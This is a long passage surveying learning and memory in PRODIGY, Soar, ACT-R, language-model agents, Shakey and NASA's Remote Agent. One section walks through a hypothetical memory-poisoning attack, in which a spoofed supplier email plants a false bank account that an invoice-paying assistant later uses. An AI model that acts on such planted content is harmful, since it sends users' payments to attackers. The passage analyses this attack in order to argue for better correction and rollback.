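Minton's learning method for PRODIGY explained why a choice had succeeded or failed, turned the explanation into a rule, simplified the rule and then monitored it in use. If testing a rule took more time than the rule was estimated to save, PRODIGY discarded it. Minton's measurements, published between 1988 and 1990, covered several hundred problems in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling work in a machine shop. Reviewing Minton's 1988 book, Zito-Wolf (1991) reports that PRODIGY kept only about 20 per cent of the rules it generated and became two to three times as fast, close to its speed with handwritten rules. Simplifying rules and discarding them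 were both critical to this result. Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with one another, and few came from successes.

*Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 1994) analysed a later set of runs on Minton's problems, with about 100 problems in each domain. The table gives the total solving time in seconds.

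| Domain | No control rules | Minton's learned rules | Human-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 2,182 | 139 | 46 |
| Robot and rooms | 4,347 | 292 | 193 |
| Scheduling | 4,391 | 1,262 | 948 |

Learned rules helped in every domain, by a factor of about 16 in block stacking but only 3.5 in scheduling. Rules written by people were better still. The factors are rough because the experiment stopped work on any problem after 150 seconds. Without control rules, PRODIGY hit that limit on 53 problems across the three domains, and how long it would have needed to finish them is unknown.

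Such a time limit can reverse the conclusion about whether learning helps. Etzioni and Etzioni reprint a hypothetical case with five problems. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the total time rises from 2,500 seconds before learning to 2,975 after, so learning seems to hurt. With a limit of 3,000 seconds, the total falls from 4,500 to 3,613, so learning helps. The learned rules had made some moderately hard problems slower and one very hard problem much faster, but the shorter limit hid the speedup. When Etzioni and Etzioni applied tests that account for the cut-off to the real data, they found that most, but not all, of the speedups were statistically significant.

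A planner that keeps everything it learns fares worse. In *Unifying Empirical and Explanation-Based Learning by Modeling the Utility of Learned Knowledge*, Holder had a simple planner save a general version of each plan it found, then timed it on separate test problems. It got faster at first, then slowed down as the saved plans accumulated. By the end it ran at 67 per cent of its peak speed on block problems and 76 per cent on robot problems. Holder points out that letting the planner save more plans could make these percentages as low as one liked. He compares this to overfitting, where a statistical model gets worse on new data because it has learned accidental details of its training examples.

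A rule's value depends on which other rules the planner already has, so judging each rule separately is not quite enough. If two rules prevent the same wasted search, adding the second saves almost nothing. *COMPOSER*, a later learning system for PRODIGY, therefore estimated each candidate rule's benefit given the rules already in use. It added one rule at a time, and only if the evidence of a benefit was statistically significant.

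### Expensive chunks

Soar could not simply borrow these filters, because a Soar agent cannot inspect or remove its rules. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) measured the resulting damage by comparing the number of rule actions a task required before and after chunking with the time spent on matching.

In all eight tasks that Tambe and colleagues report, chunking cut the number of actions by a factor of at least five, but in four of them total matching time rose or stayed about the same. In the worst case, a magic-square puzzle, Soar needed less than a sixth as many actions after learning five rules, but each action took about 25 times as long, so matching took four times as long overall. On a set of syllogisms, by contrast, ten learned rules made Soar ten times faster. The problem was uncommon, since these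 four cases were the only ones they had found among several dozen Soar tasks. But it was hard to predict, and an agent that has to act in real time cannot tolerate an occasional rule that makes each action take 25 times as long.

The number of rules was not the cause. Individual rules were expensive because Soar's matcher finds every possible way to satisfy a rule's conditions, even when the agent needs only one. Tambe and colleagues explain this with a grid on which the agent has to travel from one point to another four steps away. In the original representation, each point has an attribute called "connected" with four values, one for each neighbour. Solving the problem one step at a time, the matcher considers four possibilities per step. The learned rule covers the whole journey: if a chain of four connections links the current point to the destination, take the first step along it. To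 test that rule, the matcher follows every chain of up to four connections from the current point and creates

4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340

partial matches, all in one step. The number of partial matches grows exponentially with the length of the path. In the worst case, matching rules of this kind is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known for it.

The remedy was to forbid attributes with several values. On the grid, each point now has four separate attributes: up, down, left and right. Under the rule learned from the same journey, the agent should move up if the destination can be reached by going up, right, up and right from the current point. Each condition can match in only one way, so testing this rule creates four partial matches instead of 340. In general, the work of matching a rule now rises in proportion to its number of conditions. But the new rule covers only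 one route, while the old one covered every destination four steps away, so Soar needs 25 new rules to replace the old one. Together they create about 100 partial matches, still fewer than 340, and the difference grows quickly on longer paths.

Tambe and colleagues found the same trade-off when they ran the restricted version. In the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, chunking had raised the running time from 28.7 to 34.6 seconds with the original representation, but it cut the time from 26.7 to 8.9 seconds with the restricted one. Soar had to learn 86 rules instead of 11 to reach the same coverage, and the researchers chose the extra practice problems by hand to fill the gaps. An agent learning from whatever problems came up would probably have taken longer to benefit.

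They considered other remedies. Testing a rule's conditions in the best possible order removed between half and three-quarters of the matching work in the bad cases, but finding that order could take up to an hour for a single rule. A time limit on matching would have been easy to add, but they rejected it because the rule that ran out of time might be the one controlling an important external device at a critical moment. They also rejected having a person remove slow rules, because Soar was supposed to run without supervision.

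The restriction limits the computation needed to match each condition, but Tambe and colleagues acknowledge that it limits neither the number of conditions in a rule nor the number of rules. It also shifts work to whoever designs the representation. For instance, a set of three blocks has to become a linked list, in which the state points to the first block and each block points to the next.

### TacAir-Soar

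TacAir-Soar, the most impressive Soar application of the 1990s, relied on rules that people had written. It flew simulated military aircraft in large training exercises, and Randolph Jones, Laird and colleagues described it in *AI Magazine* in 1999. It had more than 5,000 rules and could fly most of the missions that the US military assigns to fixed-wing aircraft. It could also talk with human controllers and take new orders in flight. In October 1997 it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War '97, which ran continuously for 48 hours and involved around 700 sorties. A naval air station and an Air Force research laboratory later installed the system.

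Three conditions made this possible. Air combat is a bounded domain in which manuals and standard tactics specify much of what a pilot should do. The simulator gave the agents their sensor readings as symbols, such as the position and heading of another aircraft, so TacAir-Soar did not have to interpret camera images. The developers also spent years interviewing military experts and turning their knowledge into rules. Tambe later added a model of teamwork, called STEAM, to similar agents that piloted simulated helicopters.

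TacAir-Soar is good evidence that Soar's decision cycle can run thousands of rules in real time and switch between goals when circumstances change, but it doesn't support the claim that an agent can acquire that much expertise by chunking.

### Skill libraries for language models

A language-model agent can save the results of its work too, usually as a program or as written advice. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, is the standard early example. It used a language model to write a short JavaScript program for a task such as crafting a tool, ran the program in the game and revised it if it failed. It stored each working program with a summary in plain English. For a new task, Voyager retrieved the programs whose summaries were most similar to the task and put them in the model's prompt, so that the model could write a new program that called them.

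This differs from chunking in how the agent decides that a skill applies. A Soar rule has explicit conditions and fires if and only if they match. In Voyager, a similarity search over skill summaries suggests some skills, and the model judges whether any of them fits. Many current coding agents leave even more to the model. The scaffold lists the available skills in the prompt with a line or two about each, and the model decides which one to open. This flexibility lets the model recognize that a skill for parsing invoices might also work on receipts, but it also means the model can pick a skill that sounds relevant and doesn't fit the task.

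*Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) compares several such systems with chunking. Reflexion stores written reflections on its failures, which help in later attempts at the same task but do little for other tasks. ExpeL extracts general lessons from a set of practice problems, and Wray and colleagues consider this the closest match to compilation among the systems they found. However, ExpeL needs a separate training stage, while Soar learns while doing its ordinary work. Laird is one of Soar's creators, so it is unsurprising that the paper judges other systems by Soar's standard. The paper also argues that agents now use a great deal of computation on step-by-step reasoning and could avoid repeating it by saving the results.

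More recent systems manage their skills more strictly. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, reviewed 42 specialized systems and singled out GraSP. It selects a combination of skills using calibrated confidence estimates, which are supposed to match how often it is right. It then compiles the skills into a plan with typed inputs and outputs, verifies the plan and makes a limited number of repairs. If that fails, it replans or falls back on an ordinary ReAct loop. Fan and Lan had listed this sequence as missing from language-model agents but withdrew the item when they found GraSP. They place SkVM in the same broad family of systems that create, combine, manage and compile skills.

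Soar classifies an impasse, resolves it in an isolated substate, and compiles the result. Fan and Lan still list this full mechanism among the combinations that no system in their review has. Modern agents have parts of it. PALADIN, for example, recovers from failures in a way that Fan and Lan judge similar to Soar's in function but different in organization. Their ratings are provisional because no second coder had checked them independently.

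Libraries of this kind have their own version of the utility problem. If a scaffold lists 200 skills with 50 words on each, it adds 10,000 words to every model call, even when the agent uses none of them. Retrieving only a few skills avoids most of that added text but makes the agent more likely to overlook the right one. The masking effect could also return if a model reuses a stored program that works and never looks for a better one. It is less clear how serious these problems are in practice. Fan and Lan compare mechanisms and deliberately make no claims about performance, and Wray and colleagues do not measure what happens as a library grows. Minton's and Tambe's experiments suggest measuring total time and success on new tasks at several library sizes, with an empty library for comparison.

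### Soar with a language model

Some researchers have instead kept Soar as the main controller and used a language model to assist it. *CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to recommending films and local businesses. The language model, DeepSeek-V3, first writes about 500 initial rules for Soar. Soar then runs its normal cycle and queries the model only when it reaches an impasse.

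In one example, Soar faces a tie between *Dune*, which one rule proposes because of its genre, and *The Godfather*, which another proposes because of its rating. A converter writes out the user's tastes and viewing history, the candidates and the reason for the impasse, then asks the model to choose and give numbered reasons. A second converter turns the reasons into conditions and the choice into an action. In another example, the model recommended *Blade Runner 2049* because it was cyberpunk and the user liked that genre. From this, Soar learned a general rule that proposes a candidate if it belongs to a genre the user prefers.

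On a standard set of film ratings, CogRec's top ten suggestions included the film the user actually chose next 31.2 per cent of the time, compared with 29.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 5.1 per cent for Soar with about 20 handwritten rules and no learning. The comparison with Soar is uneven because CogRec started with 25 times as many rules. The gain over DeepSeek-V3 alone is modest, but it also appeared on the two other datasets. CogRec called the model less often as it learned, until the rate levelled off. With chunking switched off, the call rate stayed high and accuracy fell almost to that of the model alone. The drop in accuracy is surprising, because saving an answer should avoid a repeat call without making the answer better. Hu and colleagues credit the reuse of learned solutions but do not isolate the cause.

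The learned rule is also less trustworthy than one from ordinary chunking. In the block example, Soar traced the dependencies through rules that had fired. CogRec takes its conditions from the explanation the model generates, which may leave out whatever actually drove the model's choice. Hu and colleagues call the record of reasoning "machine-native and high-fidelity". That description fits the steps inside Soar but not the advice Soar received, which becomes a permanent rule even if it was wrong.

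The cyberpunk rule would have worried Tambe and colleagues too, because "preference" and "candidate" are both attributes with several values. With 10 preferred genres and 100 candidates, the matcher may have to consider 1,000 pairs to test this rule. If three candidates are cyberpunk films, the rule proposes all three, and Soar faces another tie. Hu and colleagues report how often CogRec called the model but not how long it spent matching rules, so their results do not show whether making fewer calls saved more time than the matching took.

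Yuan and colleagues deal with unreliable advice by testing it. In NL2GenSym, a language model writes Soar rules from a description of the water-jug puzzle, and Soar runs them immediately. A second instance of the model reads the record of the run and suggests corrections, which the first uses to revise the rules. More than 86 per cent of attempts produced working rules. The system also found rules of thumb that solved the puzzle in about twice the minimum number of decision cycles, roughly a thousandth of what the baseline methods needed. Running a rule is a much stronger check than asking a model whether it looks right, but it requires a task that the agent can safely attempt many times and a clear test of success. Yuan and colleagues tried the method on only one kind of puzzle.

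A robot in someone's kitchen cannot experiment freely. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes a household robot in which a Soar agent uses a language model to interpret instructions and supply common-sense knowledge. The agent would check each reply against what it has learned about that kitchen, and could ask the person to confirm a new fact or a course of action before it moved. So far this is mostly a design. Lindes and Skiker tested some of the language tasks separately with ChatGPT, but the group building the Soar agent had done little work on connecting it to a language model.

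## Memory retrieval in ACT-R

ACT-R, short for "adaptive control of thought–rational", is a cognitive architecture that the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed to model how people think. Like Soar, it runs on production rules. Its most successful part is a theory of memory, which predicts whether a person will recall a fact, and how quickly, from how recently and how often they have used it. Builders of language-model agents face a similar problem, because an agent may store thousands of notes but can fit only some of them into a prompt.

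### Buffers

Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, describe a set of modules around a central production system. There are modules for vision, hand movements, the current goal and declarative memory, which is ACT-R's store of facts. Each module exchanges information with the rules through buffers, and each buffer holds a single chunk, a small bundle of information such as 8 + 4 = 12. (In ACT-R a chunk is a piece of knowledge, not a learned rule as in Soar.)

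The rules can read only the buffers. To get a stored fact, a rule sends memory a cue, which is a partial description of the fact. The memory module searches its whole store in parallel but returns only one chunk. When the model adds 64 and 36, one rule sends a cue for the sum of 4 and 6, memory returns 10, and the next rule records the 0 and the carried 1 in the goal buffer. Only one rule fires at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds.

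### Recency and frequency

Several chunks may fit the same cue, and ACT-R chooses between them by activation. The part of activation that depends on past use is the base level:

*B* = ln(*t*₁^(−*d*) + *t*₂^(−*d*) + … + *t*ₙ^(−*d*)),

where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the times since each past use and *d* is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. With that value, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age.

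Suppose a person used one fact once, an hour ago, and another ten times, about a hundred hours ago. With time measured in hours, the single use contributes 1/√1 = 1. Each of the ten older uses contributes 1/√100 = 0.1, so together they contribute 1. Both facts therefore have an activation of ln 1 = 0.

A day later, the single use is 25 hours old and that fact's activation has fallen to −1.61. The ten uses are 124 hours old, and the other fact's activation has fallen only to −0.11. Under this formula, old memories fade more slowly than new ones, so a fact someone practised last week can outlast one they met this morning.

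Two further equations turn activation *A* into behaviour. The chance of retrieving a chunk is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*A* − *τ*)/*s*)),

where *τ* is a threshold and *s*, typically 0.4, is the amount of random noise. The time to retrieve it is *T* = *F*e^(−*A*), where *F* is a scaling constant. If the threshold in the example is −1, a person has a 92 per cent chance of recalling either fact at the start. After a day the chances are 18 per cent for the fact used once and 90 per cent for the one used ten times. When recall of the first fact does succeed, it takes about four and a half times as long.

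The formula comes from Anderson and Schooler's 1991 work on how an item's past occurrences predict when it will occur again. They found that the formula tracked the log odds of recurrence, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the item recurs and the chance that it does not. On this view, forgetting is useful because it clears away what a person is unlikely to need. The tutorial *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) objects that the ACT-R literature uses terms such as "log odds" without proving that its quantities equal them, and that the treatment of decay varies between sources without explanation. These objections weaken the claim that the formula is the best possible one more than the claim that it fits what people do.

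### Context and wrong retrievals

The full activation of a chunk adds the current context to the base level:

*A* = *B* + Σ *W_j S_j*.

Each element *j* of the current goal has a weight *W_j* and a strength of association *S_j* with the chunk. The strength is a constant minus ln(fan), where the fan is the number of facts the person knows about that element. An element associated with many facts therefore helps less in retrieving each one.

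Anderson and colleagues tested this on a 1985 experiment in which participants learned sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" and practised recognizing them for ten days. Some people and places appeared in one sentence (a fan of one) and others in three (a fan of three). If three content words share the weight equally, raising the fan of both the person and the place from one to three lowers activation by two-thirds of ln 3, or 0.73, so retrieval should take about twice as long. Practice raises the base level by roughly half the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so a little over four times as much practice should cancel the difference. Much as predicted, participants recognized high-fan sentences more slowly throughout, but by the end they recognized them faster than they had recognized low-fan sentences at the start. The correlation between the model and the data was 0.986 and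 did not depend on the two fitted parameters.

Memory retrieval in ACT-R can produce mistakes because it may return an item that only partly matches the request. Anderson and Matessa's *A Production System Theory of Serial Memory* (1997) models how people recall lists and stores each item's position within a group. A request for the third item in a group can therefore return the second.

An agent can also retrieve an outdated memory because its activation is higher than the correct one's. Suppose a bookkeeper used an old sales-tax rate fifty times about a hundred hours ago and learned the new rate an hour ago. The old rate has an activation of ln 5, or 1.61, and the new one has 0. The new rate would have needed five uses an hour ago to match the old one. Activation estimates from past use which memory will probably be useful, but doesn't measure whether that memory is still true. A more specific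 cue, such as one that includes the date, can help. But an ACT-R agent can't directly lower the old rate's activation, because its rules can neither read nor change activation values. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) says an agent can influence these values only indirectly, for example by rehearsing the new rate.

### Radar operators and algebra students

Anderson and colleagues call the fan experiment postdiction, since they had the data before they fitted the model. They came closer to prediction with a simulated naval radar task. Sixteen people learned to identify aircraft by selecting them on a screen, checking their speed, altitude or radar signal, and entering a series of key presses. Over twenty sessions of six minutes each, their average rose from 12.1 identifications to 30.4, out of a possible 32.

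The model received the same instructions in a simplified wording and stored them as facts. General-purpose rules then retrieved them one at a time and carried them out. The researchers estimated only two parameters from the data and took the rest from earlier work. The model's improvement on each part of the task matched the participants' fairly well.

The model got faster with practice. The delay before one key press, for example, fell from 1.74 seconds to 0.30. At first the model tried to retrieve the location of "Save" on the menu from memory, but the retrieval failed after 368 milliseconds and the model searched the screen instead. Each search strengthened its memory of the location. ACT-R also compiles pairs of rules that fire in sequence into single rules, which include whatever fact the first rule retrieved. By the end, the model pressed the key without consulting the instructions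 or the menu.

Anderson's research also led to the Cognitive Tutors, programs that teach algebra, geometry and programming. *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (Anderson, 2002) says a typical course contains about 500 production rules. The tutor looks for a sequence of rules that would produce the student's steps, including faulty rules that represent common errors. It also estimates which rules the student has mastered and sets exercises on the others. At the time, the tutors were reaching about 100,000 students. Anderson cites a 2001 study that found gains comparable to the best reported for human tutoring, which were two standard deviations.

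However, each of the tutors' rules covers about ten seconds of work and is much coarser than ACT-R's own rules. The tutors' success supports the idea of breaking a skill into small rules and tracking each one, but it is weak evidence for the activation equations.

### Why ACT-R did not become a general agent

A model of human cognition ought to forget, respond slowly and sometimes recall the wrong item, but these are faults in an assistant that has to pay invoices. Laird points out that ACT-R's fixed set of buffers forces it to repeatedly move intermediate results in and out of long-term memory, and that people who apply it to practical problems often add task-specific buffers. Soar, whose designers mainly wanted capable agents, puts no limit on working memory.

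ACT-R also depended on people to supply its knowledge. The radar model could take instructions for a new task, but only in a restricted format, and the instructions relied on its existing ability to read, click and press keys. ACT-R's vision module simulated where attention goes and how long that takes, but did not interpret real images. These limitations did not matter in the experiments ACT-R was built to explain.

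### From Generative Agents to learned memory

Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small village, gave each resident a language model and a long-term memory. As Wray and colleagues describe it, the memory held both observations of recent events and more abstract reflections. Some reflections summarized what had happened, such as "Klaus worked in the lab all day", and others drew conclusions, such as that Klaus is passionate about research. The system retrieved memories based on their recency, importance and relevance.

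Recency and relevance correspond loosely to ACT-R's decay and context. Importance is different because the language model rates it directly. ACT-R would have trouble recalling a severe allergy that someone mentioned once, a year ago, since its activation on the hourly scale used above would be about −4.5. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that agents which discard their least-used memories can lose rare but essential knowledge. An importance score can help keep the allergy retrievable if the model rates it as important before anyone asks about it.

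Some designers have returned to ACT-R's formula. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) proposes a simpler base level that uses the number of successful uses and the time since a qualifying one. It also adds two terms that ACT-R lacks, a credit for a reliable source and a penalty for contradictory or stale information. However, the simpler base level can give old uses too much weight. If an agent used a fact ten times a hundred hours ago and once more an hour ago, ACT-R treats this as equivalent to two uses an hour ago. If the new formula measures time from the latest use, it treats all eleven uses as if they happened an hour ago, so one recent use can greatly raise the activation of an outdated fact.

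Fan and Lan list AgeMem and Memory-R1 among the systems that instead learn from experience how to store, retrieve and discard memories. ACT-R's formula strengthens a chunk whenever the agent uses it, whereas a learned policy can respond to whether the result was good. Fan and Lan found no system that also connects activation to retrieval time and the value of an action, as ACT-R does. A learned policy is also harder to inspect, because a simple calculation can't explain why it discarded a note.

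An agent can forget a memory without deleting it. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) separates what an agent stores from what it uses, so the agent can ignore an old address when asked where someone lives now and still find it when asked where they lived before. In one set of matched comparisons, the version without forgetting scored lowest, and the version that forgot without considering the question scored second lowest.

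### Stored memory against the full record

An agent may not need a constructed memory. It could instead search the original conversations or put the entire history into the prompt. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) compared six memory systems with both alternatives. The memory systems used a language model to turn conversations into summaries, extracted facts or linked notes. The search method split the original conversations into turns and retrieved the ten that best matched the question.

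On LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long conversation histories, plain search answered 78.0 per cent correctly, and LightMem, the best memory system, answered 64.0 per cent. The choice of search tool explained much of the gap. With a weaker tool, plain search scored 63.2 per cent, which would have put LightMem ahead. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with eight search tools and eight limits on the amount of retrieved text. Plain search remained the best overall, although some memory systems were competitive when the limit was tight.

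In one of these controlled settings, plain search led by 9.7 percentage points on questions about facts that had changed, where one might expect a maintained memory to help most. Memory did better at recognizing questions that had no answer, but only by two questions out of 30. Zhou and colleagues also bypassed the search step to see what each memory still contained. Some systems had lost the information they needed while building the memory, and others had kept it but failed to find it.

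Results from putting the whole history in the prompt varied widely by model. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared this approach with Mem0, which extracts short facts and retrieves them later. *ZenBrain* (2026) reports a similar test of its own memory system. All the results below are for 500 questions with histories of roughly 100,000 tokens.

| Source | Model reading the whole history | Whole history | Constructed memory |
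|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.2% | 64.0% (LightMem) |
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | GPT-OSS-120B | 48.2% | 49.0% (Mem0, read by GPT-5-mini) |
| *ZenBrain* | GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 47.7% (ZenBrain) |
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | GPT-5-mini | 82.4% | 49.0% (Mem0) |

The studies used different prompts and graders, so small differences between rows mean little. But the contrast between GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B is large and comes from a single study. A capable model can find what it needs in a long record, while a weaker one does better with a short selection. This may also explain why results conflict on LoCoMo, a benchmark with shorter histories. *MemMachine* (2026) cites evidence that memory systems beat the full conversation, but Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit found the reverse, with GPT-5-mini scoring 92.9 per cent on the full conversation, compared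 with 57.7 per cent for Mem0.

Mem0 had reduced about 101,600 tokens of conversation to 2,909 tokens of facts, so it predictably lost some answers. But at 100,000 tokens, Mem0 became cheaper after about ten questions, even with the discount that providers give on repeated text. And once a history outgrows the context window, an agent has to select from it, whether by search or by the compaction that coding agents use.

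Agents therefore answer more accurately when they keep the original record and search it well, at least for questions about past conversations. None of these experiments isolates the effect of an ACT-R-style activation score, so they don't show whether using recency and frequency would improve the search.

### Facts, events and skills

ACT-R stores facts and skills separately and learns them in different ways. A fact has no effect until memory returns it to a buffer and a rule matches it there. ACT-R has no separate store for events, so it records them as ordinary facts. Soar has a separate store for each of the three. It records events automatically as snapshots of working memory, stores facts when a rule triggers storage, and learns skills by chunking.

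Language-model agents have kept the names of these memories but dropped most of the mechanisms. In many of them, a memory is a piece of text with a tag such as "fact" or "skill", and whatever the agent retrieves goes into the same prompt. The tag matters only if the scaffold enforces it or the model uses it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that nothing in such an agent prevents a lesson about how to do a task from overwriting a fact. Generative Agents already mixed records of the actions of Klaus, a simulated character, with a guess about what he loves.

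An attacker could target an assistant that reads a supplier's emails and pays its invoices. The attacker sends a message that appears to come from the supplier and gives a new bank account. When the assistant summarizes the day's correspondence, it saves the note "Supplier's payments go to the new account", tagged as a fact, without recording that the information came from an unverified email. A month later, the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice. The scaffold retrieves the note because it closely matches the request, and the model fills in the attacker's account number. A filter that checks only the user's request will miss the problem, because the request contains nothing suspicious.

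The payment can then strengthen the entry if the system counts successful uses, because a completed transfer looks like a success. The assistant might also save the procedure, including the account number, in a skill library, where it would remain even if the original note were deleted. An accidental error can spread in the same way, as when a summary from last spring outranks a correction from last week.

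ACT-R's separation of facts from rules would not have prevented all of this. The radar model stored its instructions as facts and had rules for obeying them, so it would have followed a false instruction too. But a researcher could identify the rule that acted on the instruction and the fact it used. ACT-R also compiled new rules gradually. A new rule started with an estimated chance of success of zero, and at the usual learning rate ACT-R had to recreate it about 14 times before the estimate reached half that of the rule it would replace. A language-model agent, by contrast, can save a procedure after a single apparent success.

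Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found much more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. They call rollback, the ability to undo a bad entry and its consequences, the rarest capability. To roll back the false account number, the assistant's operator would need to know which email it came from, which summaries and skills it was copied into, and which payments used it.

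## Planning, execution and diagnosis in Remote Agent

Remote Agent was a program that planned a spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults with little help from people on the ground. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed it between 1995 and 1999 for about $8 million. In May 1999 it ran part of Deep Space 1, NASA's probe for testing new technologies. It met all its test objectives, but a timing error froze one of its parts within the first day.

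The design drew on three decades of work on robots that plan. Such a robot has to store a description of its surroundings. If the surroundings change, that description can become false even though nothing in the robot has changed, just as an assistant's record of a tax rate can become false when the rate changes.

### Shakey's model of the world

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors, from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes five levels of control, from the vehicle itself up to the program that supervised plans. The software relied on a single world model that its routines could read and change. Shakey's vision programs were limited, so its rooms had even lighting and held boxes and wedges in plain red, grey or white.

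The model was a collection of logical statements, for example that a certain door was open. For each action, a planning program called STRIPS had a description of what must be true beforehand and which statements the action would add or delete. It searched for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true.

A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plan and monitored its progress. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how PLANEX determined which conditions had to hold at each point for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before every step, it checked these sets of conditions, starting from the end of the plan. If the final set held, the task was finished. Otherwise, PLANEX carried out the action that followed the latest set that held. If none held, it called STRIPS to produce a new plan.

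Fikes describes a scenario he anticipated, not a recorded run, in which Shakey has to bring three boxes together using a model with three mistakes. The model puts box 1 in the wrong place, omits box 5 and shows a closed door as open. On its way to where the model places box 1, the robot bumps into box 5, photographs it and adds it to the model. It tries again, finds no box at the expected spot and takes another picture, which shows that box 1 is already beside box 2. PLANEX therefore skips pushing them together. The robot then goes to fetch box 3, reaches the closed door and has to plan a new route through two other doors.

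PLANEX checked its conditions against the stored model, so it sent the robot to a closed door that the model listed as open. A false statement could remain in the model until an action happened to expose it. Fikes's colleague Munson (1971) likewise argued in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* that a robot must monitor its plans when its software cannot fully model its surroundings.

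### Brooks's objection and layered control

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to do without the central model. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), he argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date, and the robot only has to sense it appropriately and often enough. His subsumption architecture was built from layers, each connecting sensors to motors. His robot Allen had no planner. Its first layer avoided obstacles, the second made it wander, and the third headed for distant places. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one.

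*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later passage in which Brooks accepted partial models of the world. He objected to explicit goals and to traditional models with an entry for every object.

Brooks's robots moved around a laboratory much faster than robots that relied on planners, but they had trouble with longer tasks. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) found no record that Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans, had ever completed a retrieval flawlessly. Gat also pointed out that sensors can be wrong. A sonar pulse may bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, so the robot fails to detect the wall. A robot that remembers detecting the wall a moment earlier is less likely to hit it.

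Around 1990, three groups working more or less independently arrived at a similar compromise: a fast layer that reacted to sensors, a slow layer that planned, and a middle layer that chose which reaction to use next. Gat explains the division by what each layer stores. The fast layer stores as little as possible, the middle layer keeps a record of what has happened, and the slow layer stores predictions. The middle layer may change the robot's behaviour several times before the planner returns an answer. Gat also wanted the fast layer to detect its own failures so that the other layers could respond.

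These designs still relied on stored models, but were meant to limit these models to things the robot could track or predict reliably. Gat developed ESL, the language used for Remote Agent's middle layer.

### The three parts of Remote Agent

The planner-scheduler turned a few goals into a timetable. One goal was to thrust with the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Planning took 50 to 90 minutes and produced a plan of 15 to 25 activities for the next part of the system to carry out.

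That part, the Smart Executive, broke each activity into commands. It was multi-threaded, meaning that it worked on several tasks at once and switched between them. The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults using a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, describe the messages between these parts:

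| From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Mission manager | Planner | Goals for the next few days |
| Executive | Planner | The spacecraft's current state and a request for a plan |
| Planner | Executive | Activities, with ranges of permitted times |
| Executive | Flight software | Individual commands, which Livingstone also observes |
| Sensor monitors | Livingstone | Readings reduced to categories such as "high" or "low" |
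| Livingstone | Executive | The likely state of each component and, on request, a recovery action |

Livingstone looked for the most likely combination of working and broken parts that fitted the sensor readings. For example, after the Executive switches a device off, one sensor might show the switch still on and another might show current flowing. If switches stick once in 1,000 commands and each sensor is independently wrong once in 100 readings, a stuck switch is ten times as likely as two false readings. If the second sensor instead shows no current, a false reading from the first is more likely than a stuck switch.

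Repairing one part of the spacecraft could disrupt another. On Deep Space 1, the motors that pointed the engine and those that turned the solar panels communicated through the same electronics board. Restarting the board might fix a problem with the engine, but it would also interrupt control of the panels. The recovery system therefore had to take the rest of the plan into account when choosing a repair.

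### From a stuck camera to a new plan

In flight, engineers tested the whole sequence by simulating a jam in the camera's power switch. They fed the agent false readings, and no command went to the switch. This also suited the mission's managers, who, because of possible thermal effects, did not want the agent to turn the camera off.

The plan was to turn the camera off after it had photographed some asteroids for navigation. When the Executive tried to turn it off, Livingstone predicted that the readings would change to "off". They stayed "on", so Livingstone inferred a fault and reported it. The Executive requested a remedy, and the two components repeatedly tried to free the switch. The original plan remained in force during these attempts because its schedule had some slack.

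When the attempts failed, Livingstone classified the switch as permanently stuck. The Executive then dropped the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and sent the planner an updated description that included the fault. The planner produced a new plan in which the camera stayed on and drew power throughout. The Executive then left standby and resumed work. PLANEX had also retried before replanning, but Remote Agent had a separate component that diagnosed why an action had failed.

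### The flight of May 1999

The experiment lost two of its three scheduled weeks after the spacecraft had an unrelated fault on 6 May. To save time, the project skipped a 12-hour trial in which the agent would have followed a plan made on the ground. It went straight to a two-day test with onboard planning.

Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May, shortly after 11 a.m. Pacific time. The engineers soon became worried because its planner was trying and abandoning many more options than an identical planner had on the ground. They later found that the two planners had different files of asteroids to photograph, so the one in space had correctly solved a slightly different problem.

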